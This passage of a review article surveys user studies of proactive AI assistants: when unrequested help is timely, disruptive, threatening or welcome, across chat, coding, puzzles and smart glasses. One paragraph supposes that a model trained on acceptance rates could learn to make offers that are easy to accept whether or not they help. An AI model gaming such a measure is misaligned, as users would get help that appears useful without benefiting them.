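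These labels are more convincing than most labels of when someone wants help, because the researchers gave each task a specific reason not to act. A language model generated the tasks, but three people each checked 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed. The main limitation for studying unprompted help is that the user has always asked for something, so the agent can compare its plan with her instructions.

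### Speaking too early

Even useful information can come at the wrong moment. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to chat in small groups about topics such as a research question or planning a trip. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed. For each message, they marked the best point in the chat and the range of points at which it would have been acceptable.

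Fifteen language models had to place the same messages. When they could read the whole conversation first, they chose at least one participant's ideal point 57.8% of the time. When they saw the conversation live, one turn at a time, and had to decide whether to speak, they did so 19.0% of the time, and 46.4% of their placements were too early for every participant. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8%. The live task is hard for humans too, as people from outside the groups chose an ideal point 23.7% of the time.

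A live assistant has many chances to speak too soon. If the best moment is turn 26 and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly speaking at each earlier turn, there is a 53% chance it will speak too early. The models' written reasoning suggests another reason they speak too soon. In 92.8% of cases, they justified speaking by saying the message was relevant, and they almost never considered whether a later moment would be better.

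The participants agreed on a single best point for only 30% of messages, although 77% had at least one point that everyone found acceptable. A benchmark with one correct answer would therefore penalise an assistant for choices that some users like. *FLUID* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that guide people through tasks, instead gives each piece of help a window that opens when the need appears and closes when the help is no longer useful. The score varies within that window.

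Wang and colleagues got their labels from the people who would have received the help, which is a strength. But the participants judged the timing afterwards, knowing how the conversation had gone. The researchers acknowledge that a message that seems well timed in a transcript might have changed the conversation for the worse.

### Help that people accept and help that does them good

Judging an assistant by whether people accept its offers has a similar weakness. Someone may accept a summary that takes more time to read than it saves, or dismiss a correct reminder because they are busy. A model trained to get its offers accepted could learn to make ones that are easy to accept, whether or not they help. If a learned judge or a simulated user is used instead of real people, the model learns to satisfy a prediction of what people would accept, which may be wrong.

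*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants, argues that measurement is the main obstacle to progress. Researchers can train an agent to write code by running the code, but they have no agreed, validated measure of whether an unprompted offer was worth making. Older research on interruptions measured their harm carefully but had no capable assistants to apply those measures to. The survey finds that work on recent agents covers only parts of that harm, such as false alarms or mental effort.

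Health apps, by contrast, can decide at random whether to send a prompt, then compare a validated short-term outcome with and without it. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) describes a dental-care trial in which a program randomised reminders and researchers recorded when people brushed their teeth. The timing was often poor. When someone brushed after a reminder, it was 2.2 hours later on average. Because the researchers measured brushing, they could see this and look for better times.

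An assistant that reads email has no outcome as clear as brushing to measure. Its developers could withhold half of its offers at random to see what difference the offers make, but they would still have to choose which outcome to compare. Measuring time saved would count against an assistant that persuaded someone to reread an angry email before sending it. Speedup is a reasonable measure for narrow tasks with a known goal, such as laying a table. Choosing a measure is hardest for unprompted help in everyday life, where nobody has told the assistant what counts as success.

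One proposed benchmark subtracts an explicit penalty for each interruption. In a trial on 131.5 hours of labelled data, its scores could distinguish between strategies. Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty, which few of LookOut's users could do.

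## How people respond to help they did not request

Before LookOut, Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research worked on Lumiere, a system that inferred what help people needed with office software. Its Excel prototype, which they described in 1998, used Bayesian inference to combine a user's recent actions, the state of her document, any words she typed into the help box and an estimate of her skill. It then weighed the likely benefit of offering help against the interruption.

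Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant with Office 97. It used Bayesian inference mainly to answer questions that users typed, while simpler rules triggered its unprompted tips. It kept no lasting record of a user's skill, so someone who had written hundreds of letters could still get an offer of help with a letter. Users complained that the animated paper clip interrupted them and kept making the same offers. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. Its failure is a good argument against tips that ignore what users already know, but a weak argument against inferring what they need, because the product did little of that.

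Better inference doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) built PEARL, an assistant for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Each time a player linked two elements, PEARL compared the board with those of earlier players and offered an explanation. Its unprompted messages were on by default, with no minimum gap between them. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions, which they had to interpret for themselves.

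Four of the ten players objected to the interruptions. One said that PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another that it commented on every change, even unfinished ones. These players rarely complained about the content, and several liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. Three other players found the content generic or repetitive, and one got a message about an element no longer on the board. At least five of the ten minimised or abandoned the assistant, and players reported more frustration with PEARL than with the display.

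The two tools differed in too many ways to attribute all of this to the interruptions. The researchers gave only one knowledge test, after both levels, so the results don't show which tool people learned more from. In games, even correct help can harm the player. Two players felt that unrequested help spoiled the fun, much as a robot that cooks dinner harms someone who was looking forward to cooking.

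### Does the work go faster?

Programming is easier to measure, because a program can count how many tests the finished code passes. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The proactive versions put suggestions in the chat panel when students paused or their code produced an error. Students could open, copy or ignore a suggestion. One version could also preview the change in their code before they accepted it.

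| Version | Minimum wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 20 seconds | 3 | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were significant, but with standard errors of five to six points, the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The frequent version seems to have helped about as much as the one with previews, yet fewer than half of the students who tried it preferred it to ordinary chat. Students called it distracting and annoying. They also opened more suggestions per task than students with the first version (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although neither difference was significant.

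These increases may come from the assistant's access to the student's code rather than from the unprompted help. The proactive versions could read the code, but students using the ordinary chat assistant had to describe their problem or paste the code in. One student gave this as a reason for preferring the proactive version. A chat assistant that could see the code but waited for questions might have done as well.

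*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of one assistant, so it is a better guide to the effect of initiative. Eighteen computer science students each did three small Python projects. The first version only responded to requests. The second also sent messages and edited the code unasked. The third did the same, but used its own cursor to show where it was working and let students hold separate conversations about particular lines.

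The students took just under 17 minutes per project on average, with no significant difference between the versions. But they spent less time reading and using each response when the assistant was proactive, about 19 seconds instead of 34.5. Several also said that the proactive versions made them more efficient, though that impression is not evidence that they finished projects faster. With 18 students, the study could have missed a modest gain in overall speed.

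Students found the assistant more disruptive when it acted before being asked. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the proactive version without a cursor and 3.78 for the one with a cursor. Eight students said that the assistant's visible presence made its actions easier to follow. But the difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance, so students' comments support showing a cursor more than the ratings do.

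People can also like help that does them no measurable good. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people puzzles that involved sliding cars out of the way to free a red one. A third had no help, and another third could press a button to have a program make some moves. Before each puzzle, the rest chose an idle time, such as ten seconds, after which the program made a chosen number of moves by itself. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget, which dropped by one cent every second and by five cents for every move the program made.

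The program always followed the shortest solution, so both groups with help wasted fewer moves. But they got no further with the puzzles than people without help, and the timer group had less money left. The timer group still rated the program's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the button group. This difference is tentative because it was significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often people used the help or how far they got. The comparison with the group without help is firmer, and it suggests that developers shouldn't take good ratings as proof that an assistant saves effort.

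### When to interrupt

A field study gives some idea of when professionals will look at a suggestion they did not request. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 developers through five days of their usual work in May and June 2025. They used a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. An assistant in the editor offered to improve the quality of their code at three moments.

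The AI assistant made 155 offers of help just after developers had committed a change (recorded a finished piece of work), and they opened 52% of them. It made 35 offers after a developer had given the AI an unclear instruction, and they opened 46%. Of the 39 offers it made just after a developer had rejected one of the AI's edits, developers opened only 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt like advertising.

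This fits what a developer told the researchers in an earlier trial about writing code first and optimising it later. But the offers differed in more than timing. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help when it had just failed. Opening an offer also doesn't mean using the suggestion. The offers appeared on only 18 computers, so a few developers could account for much of the difference.

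The number of active computers fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Kuo and colleagues point out that engagement rates stayed steady and that eight people kept using the assistant after the study. But the rates may have stayed stable because the developers who liked the assistant least had stopped using it. In the final survey, 66% of the 15 respondents said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% called them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

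As in Pu and colleagues' study, developers dealt with unrequested suggestions faster than with answers to their own questions, averaging 45 seconds rather than 101. The researchers see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. Another possible explanation is that people save their hardest problems for the questions they ask the assistant.

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 occasions when their assistant acted without being asked. Students used its help in 53% of cases, ignored or didn't notice it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. The assistant did best after a student had changed several lines at once (73% used), written a comment in the code (69%) or run the program (67%). It did worse when it sent a message after each completed block of code, partly because it often only acknowledged the work and asked whether the student needed anything else.

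Figures from Pu and colleagues imply that about 11% of students' interactions with the assistant were disruptive in stages such as planning, reading and tidying code, compared with about 5% while writing code and 1.5% while debugging. Pu and colleagues conclude that help is most disruptive while people are writing code because they counted 18 disruptions there, but students also interacted with the assistant most at that stage. An assistant that stayed quiet only while someone was typing new code would therefore still interrupt in stages where disruption was more likely. Help is less disruptive during debugging because the student has just run the program and is waiting to find out what went wrong.

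Two of the signals that triggered the assistant were easy to misread. It treated comments in the code as a sign that the student wanted help. Students usually used that help, but one wrote comments as personal notes, so the assistant had mistaken notes not meant for it for a deliberate signal. It also treated a long pause as a moment of low mental effort, but students said they were often thinking hard during these pauses. They preferred to try solving the problem first and ask for help if they couldn't.

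In Luo and colleagues' puzzles, a pause also triggered help, and several people praised the program for stepping in when they were stuck. One likely reason is that they had chosen the length of the pause themselves. A ten-second pause may mean that one person is stuck but that another is planning her next five moves. Each person knows which is more likely for her, so letting her set the threshold gives the program information it would otherwise have to infer.

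Sensors may be able to tell the two kinds of pause apart. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people an online survey with general-knowledge questions while measuring their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with stress and effort. A program learned each person's usual pattern and offered an explanation when that person seemed to be struggling. They compared this with help given at random times and help deliberately mismatched to participants' needs.

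With well-timed help, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, the share of needs that the program missed fell from 50.9% to 22.9%, and people accepted help more often. This is some of the strongest evidence that unprompted help can improve results, because the comparison conditions also offered help. But a program that misses fewer needs may also explain more of the difficult questions, so the gain may come partly from the amount of help rather than its timing. The program also used skin sensors, which few people would want to wear to get help with their email.

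### Help that feels like criticism

People may reject even a well-timed offer of help because it implies that they can't manage. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, call this *self-threat*, a feeling that the help harms their positive view of themselves. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions, the worker asked for help, while in others a message offered it without being asked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague.

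Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and how willing they would be to accept the help.

| Helper | Who started it | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Worker asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Helper offered | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Worker asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Helper offered | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found help from both ChatGPT and a colleague more threatening when they had not requested it. The increase was small for ChatGPT, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and three times as large for the colleague. People found ChatGPT's help more threatening than the colleague's only when they had requested it.

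Harari and Amir argue that self-threat explains why people are less willing to accept unrequested help. People who felt more threatened were less willing, but the researchers didn't vary the feeling of threat separately, so it may not be the cause. The table also suggests that something besides threat affects willingness, because people were about as willing to accept requested help from ChatGPT as unrequested help from Taylor, although they found ChatGPT's help less threatening.

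A reaction to one imagined message may also fade or worsen as people receive more of them. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed students about AI tutors that step in unasked. Acceptance rose most with the belief that the tutor would adapt to the student's state of learning, and fell with how annoying students expected the interruptions to be. Their views on whether the tutor would affect their autonomy had no clear link with acceptance once the researchers controlled for the other ratings. Here too, the students were judging the help in advance.

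### Whose work is it?

People who write stories or code may care about having made the result themselves, much as some users of robot arms want to feel that they are steering. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 15 pairs of people. In each pair, one person outlined a story while the other played the AI, choosing, editing or writing suggestions with the help of a language model. The person playing the AI could watch the writer's face and screen and hear the writer think aloud, so the suggestions were probably better timed than a program's could be.

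Each writer spent 45 minutes with AI suggestions that were ready-made next sentences, which a click added to the story, and 45 minutes with suggested questions or ideas that the writer had to develop. Writers felt more autonomy and ownership with the questions and ideas, but found them more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. They felt that the AI contributed more when it supplied ready-made sentences.

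Writers typed 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as their session average, not counting text the AI supplied. Eight of the 15 said that suggestions helped when they were stuck. These results don't prove that the suggestions sped them up, because every session included suggestions. If the person playing the AI tended to step in when a writer was stuck, the writer might soon have recovered without help.

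Some writers felt both that the AI had contributed a lot and that they were still in control. This was more common when a suggestion led them to write a lot of new material without copying the suggestion itself. The researchers measured new material by changes in word choice, a crude guide to creativity, but in interviews several writers also described suggestions as a spark for their own ideas.

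People can also gain control by setting up the assistant beforehand. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had 16 people create AI partners, choose each partner's role and when it would speak, and use them for a week. People came to use this setup to plan their writing. The partners worked well when they fit the context and the writer's immediate goal, and left the writer in control. The study didn't test whether the partners helped people write better or faster.

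The students in Pu and colleagues' study disagreed about ownership of their code. One felt less ownership the more proactive the assistant was, and another felt forced to fight the assistant over the plan for the code. Several worried that they no longer understood their own programs well enough to maintain them. But one wasn't attached to the code and saw little difference between typing it and asking an AI to type it. Another was "extremely uncomfortable" with the automation but would love to have the assistant at home, the kind of conflict that a single satisfaction rating would hide.

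### Help that people welcomed

People have responded better to unprompted help in smart glasses and headsets. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google prototype that detects what the wearer is doing, suggests something useful and chooses an unobtrusive way to present it. Someone whose hands are busy cooking can accept a suggestion with a nod. In a noisy place, the headset can show an icon instead of speaking.

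Ten people tried a proactive assistant in 12 everyday scenes, such as reading a menu, shopping and visiting a museum, and compared it with an assistant that waited for spoken commands. They rated the mental demand of using the proactive assistant at 21.1 out of 100, compared with 65.0 for the other. They also preferred the proactive assistant, by 6.0 to 3.8 out of 7. Each interaction with it took longer (28.5 seconds instead of 16.4), although people usually hope such assistants will save time.

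Unlike the assistant it was compared with, the proactive assistant also let people respond with gestures and glances. Some of the benefit may therefore come from not having to speak to a headset in public, which an assistant could offer without taking the initiative. The scenes were also staged or shown as videos, so a bad suggestion mattered less to the wearer than it would to someone hurrying to catch a real bus.

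*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that can show bus times as the wearer approaches a stop or compare prices while she shops. Of the 20 people in the study, 85% were satisfied and willing to use the system in daily life. That is a good result for an early prototype, but people who say they would use a system every day may not do so. In Kuo and colleagues' study, more than half of the computers were no longer in use by the fifth day.

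How well people know a task also affects how much help they want. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes glasses that guide people through tasks step by step. Most of the 20 participants didn't find the messages intrusive, but a few who already knew the task wanted shorter ones. Clippy, Microsoft's paper clip assistant, had a worse version of this problem when it offered help to experienced letter writers. An assistant could avoid this by tracking what each person can already do.

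These assistants had several advantages over the ones that annoyed people. The wearer's hands or attention were often occupied, so asking for help took effort. In most examples, the help was a short piece of information she could ignore. She was also seldom working on a problem she wanted to solve herself. PEARL had none of these advantages, since its players were sitting at a computer with a puzzle they were meant to solve.

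### Suggesting, preparing and acting

How much an assistant does on its own also affects how people respond. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study in which 305 people considered 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted "soft paternalism", in which a system steers people toward what is presumed good for them but leaves the choice open. They consistently resisted systems that acted entirely on their own, even in some cases where they didn't think the action reduced their autonomy. Perhaps they worried about mistakes or who would be responsible for them.

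In their second experiment, Harari and Amir asked 571 workers to imagine a PowerPoint assistant that either waited for a request, offered to help or helped without asking. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when the worker had asked for help, 2.93 when the assistant offered it and 2.84 when it helped without asking. The last two didn't differ significantly, so asking permission first did not measurably make the help less threatening.

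But the assistant that went ahead only wrote a draft and attached it to a message, which is closer to preparing and suggesting than to executing on Oh and colleagues' scale of intervention depth. The worker could delete the draft, and her own slides were unchanged. The result is good evidence that unrequested help can still bother people when it comes with a confirmation button, but it is weak evidence about whether they would mind an assistant that sent the slides to the client.

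The ability to undo an action is of limited help, because the user first has to notice the action and work out what it changed. A student in Pu and colleagues' study found the collaboration chaotic because it was hard to see which part of the code the assistant had altered. A developer in Kuo and colleagues' study had to undo a set of changes that put code in the wrong place, then copy the useful parts back by hand. In early trials of Kuo and colleagues' assistant, developers wanted several small changes instead of one large one, so they could check each before accepting it. The researchers also stopped the assistant from opening the chat panel automatically, because developers found even that intrusive.

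Luo and colleagues' program acted on its own and still got fairly good ratings. People had chosen when it would step in and how many moves it would make, and they could press a button to stop it. Moves in these puzzles are also easy to reverse. A few participants thought the moves looked random or pointless, although every one was on a shortest route to the solution. The program gave no reasons, so even a correct move could look unhelpful. An agent that rearranges someone's calendar may have the same problem if that person sees only that the meetings have moved.

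None of these experiments varied only how easily people could undo what the assistant did. The assistants that people used only showed information, edited text or code, or moved pieces in a puzzle. Evidence about how people respond to agents that send their messages or spend their money comes mostly from studies of imagined scenarios. These may overstate people's resistance, since people get used to such agents by using them. They may also understate it, because reading about a mistaken purchase is less annoying than returning one.
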